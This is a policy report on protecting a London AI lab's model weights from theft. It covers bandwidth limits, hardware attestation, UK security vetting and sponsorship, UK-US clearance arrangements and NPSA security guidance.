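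The sizes are illustrative, because labs do not publish them for their leading models. Compression makes a model slightly worse, but a thief may accept that to finish the transfer in under five days. The limit also does not protect what employees remember. Nor does it stop a technician from carrying out 2 terabytes on a pocket-sized disk, so a lab that relies on a slow connection still needs to search people at the door.

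The limit has to apply to the data centre enclosure as a whole. If the enclosure has 20 connections and each allows 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses them all can copy the weights in about 22 hours. An administrator should also be unable to raise the limit from a keyboard, so RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware. Slowing the London office's own internet connection would not help, because someone using an account in London can send the weights out from Texas.

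A limit of 10 megabits per second would be generous for a lab's internal use. Sending a model's answers to one person at about 50 words a second takes roughly 2,400 bits per second, so the connection could serve about 4,000 people at once. That might cover the research staff of a large lab if they exchanged only text, but millions of customers would need a much faster connection. The lab could keep an unreleased model behind the slow connection and move it to a faster one only when it decided to sell access.

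### Ways to close the gap

The government could ask a lab to keep a copy of its model in a British data centre and have London staff and British public bodies use it. Stargate UK was meant to serve some of those users. In return, ministers could offer quicker access to grid connections. The Data Centre Covenant, which they published in October, gives this to "strategic" data centres that pass voluntary tests on matters such as environmental standards and skills. Ministers could add a test on protecting model weights, and developers could then design the enclosure and its limits on outbound data before construction, when changes are cheapest.

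A British copy would give spies one more place to steal from and leave the American copies no better protected. It would also be expensive. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States. A British copy makes sense when the government needs a model for its own secret work, but as a general way of protecting the lab's weights, it would probably do more harm than good.

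Relying on an American assessment would avoid the extra copy. A US agency or an approved auditor would inspect the data centre and send its findings to British officials. This is cheaper, and an American inspector can enter the site.

But an American assessment might not cover the lab's commercial weights. An auditor may have approved one part of a data centre to hold US government data while the weights are in another part. British officials would also have to accept conclusions they could not test. The lab might move the weights to a different building a month later, so any agreement should require it to report such moves and obtain a new assessment.

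Hardware attestation would let an inspector check a distant computer without visiting it. The computer uses a special chip to prove which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate that others can use to check its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software.
3. The inspector sends a random number, which prevents the server from replaying an old answer.
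4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number together.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved software.

A lab can encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines that pass this check. Someone who copied the stored files would then have 2 terabytes of unreadable data, unless they also obtained the key.

Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. A server in Texas can pass the check while an unencrypted copy of the weights sits on a disk in Ohio. The fingerprint also shows only that the software is the approved version. If that version has a flaw that leaks weights, the server will still pass, so someone has to examine the code each time the lab updates it. The inspector must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker who extracted the key from a chip could forge its answers.

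The best first step is to remove copying rights from London accounts wherever staff can work without them, which requires no clearance or new building. The lab could then physically limit outbound data at the American site and use attestation to show that the approved software is in place. An American assessor would still have to look for unregistered copies and check the physical limit, because neither is visible from London.

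## Vetting the staff and finding a sponsor

Even if a lab removes copying rights from most London accounts, a few people in the office will still be able to copy the weights or change the controls that protect them. The lab can check their references and past jobs, but it cannot search MI5's records. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) can get those records checked, but neither an engineer nor a lab can request this directly.

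### What each level checks

The employer carries out the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check, and UKSV handles the clearances above it. The table follows the government's guide to clearance levels, *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024.

| Level | Checks | Access | Longest time before a formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, with supervision and written authorisation | None stated |
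| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) and Level 1B | Baseline, plus a questionnaire, company records, all convictions and MI5 records | People, information and sites that terrorists might target | 10 years; 5 for contractors without a cleared site |
| Security Check (SC) | The same, plus credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years; 7 for contractors without a cleared site |
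| Developed Vetting (DV) | The same, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET | 7 years |

An enhanced version of SC adds an interview and questions about finances and internet use. The government reserves it for specified roles, including posts that give unusual access to certain information systems. A lab's system administrators would fit that description well, but only the government can add a post to the list.

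The guide sets no minimum period of residence in the UK, but checkers need enough records to examine. The Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), recruitment guidance from the Welsh Parliament, asks whether candidates have lived in the UK for three years and adds that a shorter stay is not necessarily a bar. Higher clearance levels come with longer expected residence. Security Cleared Jobs' *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a job board's guide, gives five continuous years as the norm for SC, and Careers in Defence, another recruitment site, gives roughly ten for DV. These are recruiters' summaries, so a lab should treat them as signs of likely difficulty and ask its sponsor about individual cases.

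Current processing times are not public. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives the last published targets and UKSV's results for 2022. The targets were to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. UKSV missed them badly, completing 7% of DV cases on time in April and 15% of CTC and SC cases in September. In November it completed 54% of DV cases and 36% of CTC and SC cases on time, and DV renewals were taking 255 days on average.

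Ministers say performance has since recovered. Dan Jarvis (2025) said in *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, that UKSV had met its targets for every type of clearance since April 2024. He said the same in April 2026, in *Defence* (2026), but declined to release detailed figures. When an MP asked what share of DV cases had taken no more than 95 days, Jarvis replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets and regularly reviews them with its customers. The targets of 25 and 95 days may therefore have changed.

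Vetting is cheap compared with an engineer's salary. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Scheme of Charges* (2026) sets aviation industry prices of £115 for a CTC and £150 for an SC. It lists no price for DV, which cost £2,850 in 2024, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?*. The same guide estimates that a baseline check by an outside firm costs £80 to £150.

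### How an employee gets a sponsor

UKSV sends back any application that arrives without a registered sponsor. For an engineer whose lab has a Ministry of Defence contract, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The ministry's project team identifies the need for vetted staff and starts the process. This can happen during bidding if the bidder has to see sensitive material, as the defence minister Louise Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Defence*, told Parliament.
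2. The lab carries out the baseline check. It must confirm the engineer's identity and right to work before anyone starts the application.
3. The sponsor confirms that the role needs the clearance and opens an application on UKSV's portal. The sponsor is the ministry, or the lab's own security controller if the lab has a sponsorship account.
4. The engineer completes the questionnaire, and UKSV makes its checks. It cancels the application if the engineer is under police investigation.
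5. The department responsible for the post usually makes the decision, although UKSV sometimes makes it.

A sponsor must show that the particular role requires access. Neither an engineer's seniority nor a lab's wish to reassure customers is enough. The sponsor must also tell UKSV about anything of security interest in the engineer's personnel file, according to *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor*.

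The clearance belongs to the sponsoring authority, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV) expects that authority to report when the engineer leaves or no longer needs the clearance. An engineer who joins a lab from a defence contractor therefore can't use their old clearance there unless a new sponsor takes it over. While the clearance lasts, the sponsor must watch for changes in the engineer's circumstances and report security concerns to UKSV. The government calls this aftercare.

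### What IPSA asks of an employer

A company that wants its own sponsorship account needs Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA). IPSA does not require a cleared site, so it is the closest existing fit for a lab that keeps its weights elsewhere.

The rules are in the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021). The company needs a board contact and a personnel security controller, as a cleared site does, and both must hold at least Security Check (SC) clearance. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) then assesses the company under seven headings. ISAC's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Personnel Reliability Framework* explains them.

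| Heading | What a lab would have to show |
|---|---|
| Governance and leadership | Named roles, oversight by the board, and working links between security and human resources |
| Insider threat risk assessment | A register of risks that considers each role as well as the person in it, with a full review at least twice a year recommended |
| Pre-vetting screening | A recorded reason for every clearance, and a vetting register on a computer system approved for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
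| Ongoing personnel security | Procedures for personal changes, foreign travel, incidents and leavers |
| Monitoring and assessment of workers | Regular reviews of each clearance, and a written policy on which behaviour the company watches and how it responds |
| Investigation and disciplinary practices | A record of each incident and its outcome |
| Security culture and behavioural change | Regular training and communications |

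Much of this would help protect model weights. A lab could list "engineer who can copy the newest model" as a high-risk role and review everyone in it twice a year. The same standards apply to vetted people the company sponsors at subsidiaries and subcontractors. A lab that rented space in a British data centre could in principle sponsor the technicians there, who might otherwise be the weak point.

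The assessment still has limits. ISAC looks at how a company manages vetted people, not at its personnel security as a whole. It would not test whether an engineer could send the weights to an outside server. It also keeps its scoring criteria secret, and a company that fails cannot appeal. An approved company submits a short report each year and fresh evidence every three years, which is less often than ISAC visits cleared sites.

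### Why a lab without defence work cannot qualify

To apply for IPSA, a company must have a contract with the Ministry of Defence, with one of the ministry's suppliers, or with an international equivalent such as NATO. It must also need vetted staff for classified work, and have at least 20 vetted people or expect to within three years. A company with a cleared site must join IPSA whatever its size.

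A lab that sells only to commercial customers fails the first two tests, as does one that builds a public website for a civilian department. A lab with a defence contract but only five engineers who need clearance would have too few to meet the numbers test, so the ministry would sponsor the five itself.

The IPSA policy recognises workers who need vetting to enter a particular site, even if they never handle SECRET papers. A lab with twenty engineers maintaining its software inside a naval base might therefore come close to qualifying. But the engineers would be cleared because of their work at the base, and the lab couldn't use the arrangement to vet a colleague who handles model weights in London.

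The government has considered opening IPSA to suppliers of every department. The framework document mentions work on the idea, and an undated Cabinet Office page on ISAC set out an aim to expand across government within three years, but there is little sign that this has happened. According to *Industry Security Notices (ISNs)* (2025) from GovDiff, which tracks changes to government web pages, the Ministry of Defence withdrew its 2021 notice on IPSA in October 2024 as "superseded by existing policy". In April 2026 the ministry still described IPSA as something a company obtains when a contract requires it.

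Expansion to all departments would help a lab that does secret work for, say, the Home Office, but not a lab whose only secrets are its own. To sponsor people because of the model weights they can access, the government would have to make three further changes.

Officials would first have to recognise model weights as a reason for vetting. The guide to clearance levels is a good starting point because SC and DV also cover people who don't handle classified material but could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". An engineer who can copy a model capable of disabling a power grid arguably fits that description. This wording supports vetting much more firmly than the loose wording in UKSV's guide for applicants. Officials would still need to list which models qualify, or every software company with a valuable product could make the same claim.

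A department would also have to take responsibility for the posts. Under the guide, the department responsible for a post sets its vetting requirement, and no department is responsible for an engineer at a private lab. The Cabinet Office is the obvious candidate, since it makes vetting policy and now houses AISI. It would have to decide which roles qualify, rule on difficult cases and accept some blame if a vetted engineer stole a model.

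Finally, the Cabinet Office would have to rewrite the eligibility rules for IPSA so that an agreement to protect listed weights could qualify a lab in place of a defence contract. Because these rules are administrative policy, ministers could probably change them without Parliament if labs joined voluntarily. Forcing a lab to keep unvetted staff away from its own property would need legislation.

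Aviation provides a precedent for compulsory vetting in private companies. The Transport Secretary issues a direction listing the aviation roles that need vetting and the level for each, and airports and airlines tell applicants which clearance they need. Most people in these roles will never see a SECRET document. In the nuclear industry, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess how companies screen and vet their workers. A frontier AI scheme could combine the two, with a minister listing the roles and a specialist body inspecting the labs.

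### A 300-person office

Suppose the government adopts such a scheme and a London lab with 300 staff joins it. The lab stores its weights in an American data centre. Its best current model would do SECRET-level harm if stolen, and it is training another that might do TOP SECRET-level harm. The numbers in each group are illustrative, and the times are UKSV's last published targets.

| Group | People | Level | Time for 85% of cases | Cost of clearances |
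|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, policy, legal and office staff with no access to weights | 120 | Baseline | Up to the employer | None |
| Researchers who can run models but not copy them | 110 | Baseline | Up to the employer | None |
| Guards, cleaners and building technicians who work unescorted on research floors | 30 | CTC | 25 days | £3,450 |
| Engineers who can copy weights or read the most important training methods | 35 | SC | 25 days | £5,250 |
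| Administrators who can switch off the controls or release encryption keys | 5 | DV | 95 days | £14,250 |

The clearances would cost £22,950 at the aviation prices and the 2024 price for DV. The lab would spend more on people to run the scheme.

The CTC group is the least certain. The usual grounds for a CTC concern terrorism, so the government would have to assess the office as a likely terrorist target or add espionage to the criteria. Adding espionage would make sense, since a spy, like a terrorist, could get in as a cleaner.

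The 110 researchers could also move up a level to SC, because someone who can run an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off may be able to do harm without copying it. This would cost another £16,500 and make every new researcher wait for clearance. It would be simpler to limit that access to a dozen people and vet only them to SC.

The scheme would start slowly because the lab cannot sponsor anyone until its own controller has a clearance. Most of the engineers would have clearances after about eight weeks if the controller's SC took 25 days, UKSV took a week to open the sponsorship account, and the engineers' SC took another 25 days. The administrators would need about 18 weeks. ISAC must also assess the lab before UKSV opens the account, and the government does not say how long that takes.

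Even if UKSV met its targets exactly, about 10 of the 65 people in the CTC and SC groups would wait longer than 25 days. At the September 2022 rate, only about 10 would have an answer within 25 days. The lab should give new engineers useful work that needs no clearance and avoid planning a model launch around the date clearances are expected.

If 10 of the 35 engineers have lived in Britain for less than five years, they would not necessarily fail vetting. *SC - Guidance Pack for Applicants* (2024) lists several possible results between approval and refusal, including clearance with restrictions and clearance with an early review of a particular risk, usually after 18 months to two years. An existing American clearance might help an engineer who recently arrived from the United States, depending on the agreements between the two countries.

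If UKSV cannot find enough records to clear an engineer, the lab should not treat this as evidence of disloyalty. The engineer could move to the run-only group and ask a vetted colleague to do any step that needs the files. This would be a minor nuisance for someone who copies weights twice a year but could mean a different job for someone who changes models every day. The lab could meanwhile screen the engineer itself, using NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) as a guide. The UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) Policy* (2024) also lets an employer take on someone with limited UK residence and manage the risk.

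### Whether vetting prevents theft

No published British study seems to measure how far vetting reduces theft by insiders. The audit figures measure how quickly UKSV works but not whether its decisions are right. UKSV warns that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability, and some well-known insiders had passed vetting, including Edward Snowden, who held a Top Secret clearance when he copied files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. Cases like his show that vetting can fail but not how many thefts it prevents, because a spy who is refused clearance never gets the chance to steal.

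A good study of whether vetting reduces theft would be hard to design because theft is rare. Suppose one unvetted employee in 1,000 would steal secrets during the study, and vetting halved that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group. They would also have to give everyone in the unvetted group access to secrets, which no government would allow. Some thefts would also go undetected.

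Researchers could learn something from refusals and later incidents, but the government keeps those figures secret. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on freedom of information disputes, upheld the Cabinet Office's refusal to say how many people had applied for SC and DV in 2023, how many it had refused and why. The Cabinet Office argued that publishing the reasons would help hostile states coach applicants. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) also records that the Cabinet Office did not know the outcome of some DV cases because departments had not reported their decisions to UKSV, so even an official evaluator with full access would find gaps.

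Without direct evidence, the case for vetting depends on what the checks can find. They can reveal serious debt, a concealed conviction or a link to a foreign intelligence service that MI5 already knows about. They are less likely to catch someone with a clean record whom a foreign service approaches three years later, so aftercare and limits on copying probably matter more than the initial check. Vetting the 40 people with the most dangerous access is still a sensible precaution at this price, but it would be a mistake to relax technical controls because those people had passed.

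### Delay, foreign talent, privacy and discrimination

Labs hire in a fast market, and a candidate may accept another offer while waiting for clearance. UKSV advises applicants not to resign from their current job until they have a decision, so a new recruit could start months late. Ministers' record of meeting their targets for two years doesn't help a lab estimate the wait for a Brazilian engineer who has lived in four countries. Neither does *Vetting better*, UKSV's own account in Civil Service World of how it cleared its backlog. The lab can avoid most of the problem by hiring people into baseline roles and giving them more access later.

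The loss of foreign researchers is a more serious concern. UK Security Vetting says "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days", and SC does not usually require citizenship. But residence can matter almost as much as nationality for people who have just moved to London, and top researchers can easily find work in California. A lab might lose one or two people under a scheme covering 40, but a scheme covering all 300 could make the London office a poor place to do research, and the work might move to a country where British officials have no influence over its security.

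Vetting is also intrusive. A DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family relationships, drug use, foreign travel, money and general political views. The financial review can include a partner's income and debts. The government normally keeps an SC applicant's data for 15 years after the clearance ends. Staff who joined a company to build software may reasonably object to giving the state this much personal information.

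UKSV says it asks only about matters relevant to security, and the Cabinet Office's *Obtaining personal information held by UKSV* (2020) explains how people can request their data. Government vetting may also be less intrusive than a lab's own vetting, which the SL5 Task Force's draft standard relies on. A lab that vets its own engineers could end up holding details of their debts and relationships. Whoever does the checks, the lab should let staff decline them and stay on in a job without access to the weights, if it has one.

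The hardest objection to answer is that vetting discriminates. UKSV looks at an applicant's connections with countries that have difficult relations with Britain, so a Chinese or Iranian researcher is likely to face more questions than a Canadian one. The security reason is that those states put pressure on people with relatives at home. UKSV says that it weighs individual circumstances and does not allow cultural bias to affect its judgement. An employee who loses or fails to get a clearance can appeal within the organisation that made the decision, and then has 28 days to notify an independent panel of a further appeal.

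Outsiders cannot check whether the system is fair, because the government does not publish refusal rates. Job applicants who never receive an offer have no right of appeal, and the government may not tell them why it refused them. To save trouble, a hiring manager might also avoid Chinese candidates before UKSV sees their applications. If ministers extend vetting to labs, they should give an independent reviewer confidential figures on refusals and delays by nationality, and require departments to report every decision so that the figures are complete.

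## Using UK clearances in the United States and US clearances in the UK

A London engineer who has passed Security Check (SC) may well need to work with colleagues in San Francisco. A UK clearance does not become a US one, or vice versa, but each government accepts the other's assurance that a person or site holds a clearance for a stated purpose, such as a visit or a contract. The government that accepts the assurance still decides for itself what to disclose.

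### The 1961 agreement

The governing text is the General Security Agreement between the UK and the US, dated 14 April 1961 and since amended. The 2002 treaty *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (UK government, 2005) applies the agreement together with an Industrial Security Annex of 18 April 1984. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2009), on soldiers' equipment, also cites a Security Implementing Arrangement of 27 January 2003.

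The agreement was itself still a classified document in March 2000, when the defence minister John Spellar told an MP that both governments would have to consent to its release, according to Hansard (2000). Newer agreements are easier to read, such as the one in the UK government's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026). The American rules for cleared contractors, Part 117 of Title 32 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), describe what bilateral agreements of this kind do:

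- Each government gives the other's classified information substantially the same protection as the other would.
- The agreement limits how the recipient may use the information and whether it may pass it to a third country.
- Neither government has to share anything, and the agreement does not authorise the release of any particular document.

A clearance is never enough by itself to give someone access to a document. An SC clearance shows that the UK trusts an engineer with SECRET material, but a US agency must still decide that the UK may have the document and that the engineer needs it.

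American and British companies cannot verify each other's clearances themselves. If an American contractor wants to send secret work to a London lab, it must ask DCSA, the US agency that oversees cleared contractors, to confirm the lab's site clearance with the British government. The contractor has to repeat the check every year, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. ISAC makes similar enquiries for British companies. The UK National Security Authority, part of the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group, has overall responsibility on the British side, according to the group's *Exchanging classified information internationally*.

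A lab could also use this channel to avoid having its London office cleared. The Ministry of Defence could place the logistics contract with the American parent and send the list of flaws to a cleared site in California, where DCSA would oversee its protection on Britain's behalf. The parent would have to store the British papers separately and get British consent before showing them to anyone from a third country. This would suit a lab whose best engineers are in California, but not a ministry that wants its own inspectors to inspect the site.

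### Arranging a classified visit

The Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office (IVCO) handles classified visits by staff of cleared companies. For a British engineer going to San Francisco, the procedure is as follows:

1. The engineer completes a request form naming the site, the subject and a government or military contact.
2. The lab's security officer confirms that the engineer's clearance is correct and will remain valid throughout the visit.
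3. IVCO checks the form and sends it to the British Embassy in Washington, which enters it in the US Department of Defense's visit system.
4. The American visit offices decide whether to sponsor the visit, decline to sponsor it or refuse it.

The visitor's government also uses the request to give its security assurance, according to a US Department of Defense handbook. The request must reach IVCO at least 35 working days, or about seven weeks, before the visit. For short-notice visits, the minimum is 14 days. The American system closes around New Year, so a lab planning a January visit has to apply well before Christmas.

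DCSA's *FAQs* explain the three outcomes. If an American agency sponsors the visit, its approval lists what the host may disclose, and the host needs no separate export authorisation. If no agency sponsors it, the visit can still go ahead provided the host has an export authorisation for the information. After a refusal, the British engineer may still come but can discuss only public information. The host must not tell the visitor the limits of the approved access, so the engineer may not know why a colleague will not answer a question.

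To send an American to London, the employer's security office applies to DCSA, which asks for five working days on top of the 20 that IVCO requires. DCSA accepts requests only from cleared contractors, only for their own employees, and no more than 90 days before the visit. IVCO then consults the British authority responsible for the material and sends an approval letter to the host's security officer. A one-time approval lasts up to three years for an inward visit, compared with one year for an outward visit.

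### Who can hold an American clearance

Only US citizens can get a US personnel clearance, a stricter rule than the UK's for SC. A non-citizen who needs classified US information for work at a US contractor can get at most a limited access authorisation, which the government grants only in rare cases.

The contractor must show that the person has "unique or unusual skills", that a specific government contract urgently needs them, and that no cleared or clearable American is readily available. A leading AI researcher might easily meet the skills requirement, but it is harder for a lab that employs hundreds of American researchers to show that no such American is available.

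A senior official at the contracting agency must support the request. The contractor also needs an approved plan for controlling access, and either an export licence or a written decision that the information may go to the person's country. DCSA then asks for a Tier 5 investigation, which is the kind used for Top Secret, although the authorisation only allows access up to Secret. Non-citizens cannot start work on a temporary clearance while they wait, as Americans sometimes can.

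The authorisation covers one contract and ends with it. It excludes intelligence information, secret communications equipment and codes, nuclear weapons data, and anything the US has not approved for release to the person's country. The intelligence exclusion matters for labs because adapting a model for intelligence analysts is one of the more likely kinds of secret work. An agency can still grant access directly, outside the contractor rules, but the lab cannot count on it.

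An American parent company's site clearance does not extend to its British subsidiary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company to exist under US law and be located in the United States, and officials assess a parent and its subsidiary separately. A London subsidiary meets neither requirement, and a London branch that is legally part of the American company does not meet the second. Either office therefore needs its own British clearance.

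### Three moves between London and San Francisco

The third-country national in the table is an Indian researcher who holds SC clearance through a job at a cleared London lab. The answers depend on both who employs each person and where they work.

| Person and arrangement | Who vouches for them | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| British researcher with SC visits San Francisco for the London lab | The lab's security officer to IVCO, then the British government to the US | The information and dates approved for the visit |
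| The same researcher joins the American parent | The parent and the contracting agency to DCSA, followed by an American investigation | One contract, up to Secret |
| Cleared American comes to London for the parent | The parent's security office to DCSA, then the US government to IVCO | Material that British officials approve for the visit |
| The same American joins the British subsidiary | A British sponsor to UK Security Vetting | The role that the sponsor certified |
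| Indian researcher with SC reads US material in London | The British government, after the US has released the material to Britain | Any American condition on nationality |
| The same researcher joins the American parent | The parent and the contracting agency to DCSA, followed by an American investigation | Material the US may release to India |

The British researcher would probably find a visit simpler than a transfer, but the Code of Federal Regulations forbids contractors to use visit approvals to employ foreign nationals who need export-controlled information. Long assignments are possible only when a contract or government agreement makes them essential. If the researcher does join the parent, the SC helps as evidence in the application, but its British sponsor no longer has a reason to maintain it. The rules also bar contractors from posting a non-citizen abroad on classified work,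 so a researcher with the new authorisation who wanted to return to London after a year could not continue the project there.

The American engineer who moves to London keeps a valid clearance while working for the parent on a specified classified contract. However, contractors may not store classified American documents at an overseas subsidiary, so the lab's London office cannot hold them, even in a British-approved suite. The documents must stay at a site the US government controls, such as its embassy or a military base. If the contract or an export authorisation justifies it, an official there can let the engineer take a document out for the day in return for a receipt.

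The one way around this is for the US to transfer the material to the British government, which can pass it to the cleared London site. The site then holds it under British rules, and the American engineer reads it there as an approved visitor. The engineer still cannot see British material marked UK EYES ONLY.

If the engineer joins the subsidiary instead, the parent no longer employs them and cannot maintain their American clearance. The subsidiary needs a British sponsor. ISAC can ask the US authorities to confirm the engineer's earlier status, but the sponsor decides what the new role requires.

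The Indian researcher's case is the least settled. In an August 2011 diplomatic note on dual and third-country nationals, the US Department of State (2011) proposed an understanding that employees with suitable British clearances may see classified American defence articles, in line with the 1961 agreement. This would let the researcher read an American document in London. But the 2009 memorandum on soldiers' equipment defines a "third party" to include anyone whose government is neither British nor American, and these agreements normally include restrictions on third parties. The two texts serve different purposes, so the lab should get written American consent for the particular project before relying on the general note.

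In San Francisco, the same researcher's Indian citizenship would matter more than the British clearance. A limited access authorisation would cover only information that the US may release to India, and would exclude secrets that Britain had supplied unless Britain consented in writing. The researcher might therefore be unable to read a document in California that they could read in London. A Chinese citizen could presumably see almost nothing under such an authorisation.

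A short visit might avoid the problem, since the British government would give the assurance for someone it had vetted. The published procedure does not make clear whether American officials would accept that assurance for an Indian citizen, and they are free to refuse.

### Why the agreements leave out company weights

All of these procedures concern government secrets. The 2002 treaty and the 2009 memorandum both define classified information as "official information" that carries a security marking. A lab's commercial weights are neither official nor marked. They are also not controlled unclassified information, the American category below Secret and Confidential, because that category excludes data that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or from work done for the government.

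A British engineer can therefore fly to San Francisco and, if the parent company allows it, copy its most valuable model without a visit request, SC clearance or approval from either government. Other American restrictions could still apply, as the bar on foreign nationals did in June 2026, but they do not involve checking whether the engineer is trustworthy.

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025, does not change this. The White House's text of the deal proposes that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, exchange staff, and that the two countries work together on research security. It does not mention clearances, creates no legal obligations and leaves existing agreements as they are. An AISI scientist on such an exchange would still need an assurance through the usual government channels before seeing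 American secrets.

### What an arrangement for lab staff would need

Before the UK and the US could recognise each other's vetting for access to listed models, each would have to start doing that vetting itself. The UK cannot sponsor an engineer for clearance just because they guard commercial weights. US contractors face a similar barrier because they may request clearances only for people who need them for classified contracts, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

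They would then have to agree which models and roles the arrangement covered, and which British check matched which American one. The 2011 note is a useful precedent, because in it the US accepted Britain's basic pre-employment check as adequate screening under its arms export rules without treating the check as an American clearance. In a similar note, the US could accept SC for engineers who can copy a listed model. The 2011 note was not binding under international law, so ministers might be able to agree a new one fairly quickly, although it would depend on the labs' cooperation.

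For companies and third-country nationals, the best model is the defence trade treaty that the two countries signed in 2007. It lets approved British and American organisations exchange many defence items without an American export licence, according to the UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020). The US and UK governments' *Implementing Arrangement Pursuant to the Treaty* requires most people who handle those items in Britain to have at least SC clearance and a need to know. Someone with close ties to a country of concern gets no access until the two governments have consulted and agreed.

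The treaty also has a procedure for dealing with a company that one side stops trusting. Either government can raise a concern, and the other has 24 hours to offer reassuring information. If the concern remains, the first government can have the company suspended, and the two must consult within 30 days. An arrangement for labs would need to work as quickly for individuals. If Britain withdrew an engineer's clearance, the lab's American parent company should be able to cut off the engineer's access to the model weights the same day, without waiting to establish whether the concern was justified.

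The strongest objection is that the arrangement could exclude foreign researchers who are hard to replace. Under the treaty's rule, either government can keep a person out if it has doubts, and the person may never learn which government objected. A defence company can usually find an engineer from one of the two countries instead, but a frontier lab may have hired someone because few others in the world can do the work. The governments should therefore limit the arrangement to the small group who can copy weights or switch off their protections, set a deadline for decisions, and let the lab decide what access everyone else has.

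## Advice and oversight from the National Protective Security Authority

A London lab can ask the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) for advice immediately, without a contract, sponsor or clearance, whereas an agreement with Washington on vetting lab staff could take years. The lab can ignore the advice because NPSA has no power to compel companies to act.

### Whom NPSA advises

NPSA replaced an older part of the government that had concentrated on terrorist threats to infrastructure. Its remit also covers technology companies and research, because it considers British science as vulnerable to theft by foreign states as infrastructure is to terrorism. It studies threats, runs training and publishes guidance, most of it on a public website. In describing its work, NPSA mentions no power to enter premises, give orders or impose fines.

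NPSA gives some advice in person, but frontier labs may not be a priority. Its *Contact Us* page lists its core customers as critical national infrastructure, government and "other high risk, sensitive sectors". Its list of infrastructure sectors includes data centres and civil nuclear sites but not AI labs. A lab could argue that it belongs on the list, since the official definition covers systems whose loss or compromise could significantly affect national security. A lead government department would decide, but the list doesn't give one for AI. The Cabinet Office is the natural department to ask, since it is now responsible for AI strategy.

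NPSA is exempt from freedom of information law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether NPSA already advises Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Guidance a lab could adopt now

NPSA's *Secure Innovation*, a campaign shared by the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), is the nearest thing to a guide for AI companies. The campaign's booklet, NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* (2023), is for start-up founders, and some of its advice, such as turning on the firewall, falls far short of what a frontier lab needs.

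The authority's central method works for a company of any size. The company identifies the assets it could not survive losing, puts a physical or digital barrier around each, and admits only trusted people who need access. A London lab would make one director responsible for security, then list who can reach each asset and how. If the list for an unreleased model has 400 names, the lab should first review which of them need access.

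NPSA and NCSC recommend regular backups of critical data, stored apart from the main system, so that a business can survive a ransomware attack. But each backup of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen, so the lab should keep as few as it can, encrypt them and store the keys elsewhere.

The booklet also covers investors and suppliers. In one of its cases, a British engineering company accepted a foreign takeover and signed agreements to transfer technology to the buyer before the sale was complete. Two years later the buyer had still not completed the deal, and the company faced administration. A lab negotiating with an investor could avoid this by showing test results and accounts but withholding training code until the deal closes.

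The government also subsidises security reviews by approved consultants for up to 500 small and medium-sized companies. Each company pays £500 and the government £2,500, according to Cyber Exchange's *The Government launches the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme*. The three frontier labs are too big to qualify, and a £3,000 review would be too brief to test their security properly.

NPSA's material on insiders is more useful to a large lab. NPSA (2023) counts employees, contractors and business partners as insiders. NPSA's *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* sets out six steps for a working group, which in a lab should include someone who understands the research. The table applies these steps to an imaginary contractor who runs the London office's door passes and cameras.

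| Step | What the lab might write down |
|---|---|
| Identify the critical assets | Research floors, whiteboards, unlocked computers |
| Identify the threat | A foreign service that wants someone inside the office at night |
| Assess the likelihood | Moderate: the contractor works alone and has few ties to the lab |
| Assess the impact | High: the contractor can issue a pass and delete the recording of its use |
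| Review existing measures | The contractor's employer did a background check, but the lab never saw the result |
| Propose new measures | A second person approves each pass; the system copies its logs to a place the contractor cannot edit |

A role-based risk assessment is worth doing because it identifies people a list of senior researchers would miss. NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* uses a fictional manufacturer with about 500 people, whose security team assesses the whole organisation together. A London lab of similar size could do the same if it included administrators in California with power over London systems.

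Staff who are leaving deserve particular attention, and NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) has a section on exit procedures. The *Secure Innovation* booklet describes an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly resigned, copied its intellectual property to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Police stopped the employee before the flight. A lab could withdraw someone's permission to copy files on the day they resign and check what they downloaded over the previous few months.

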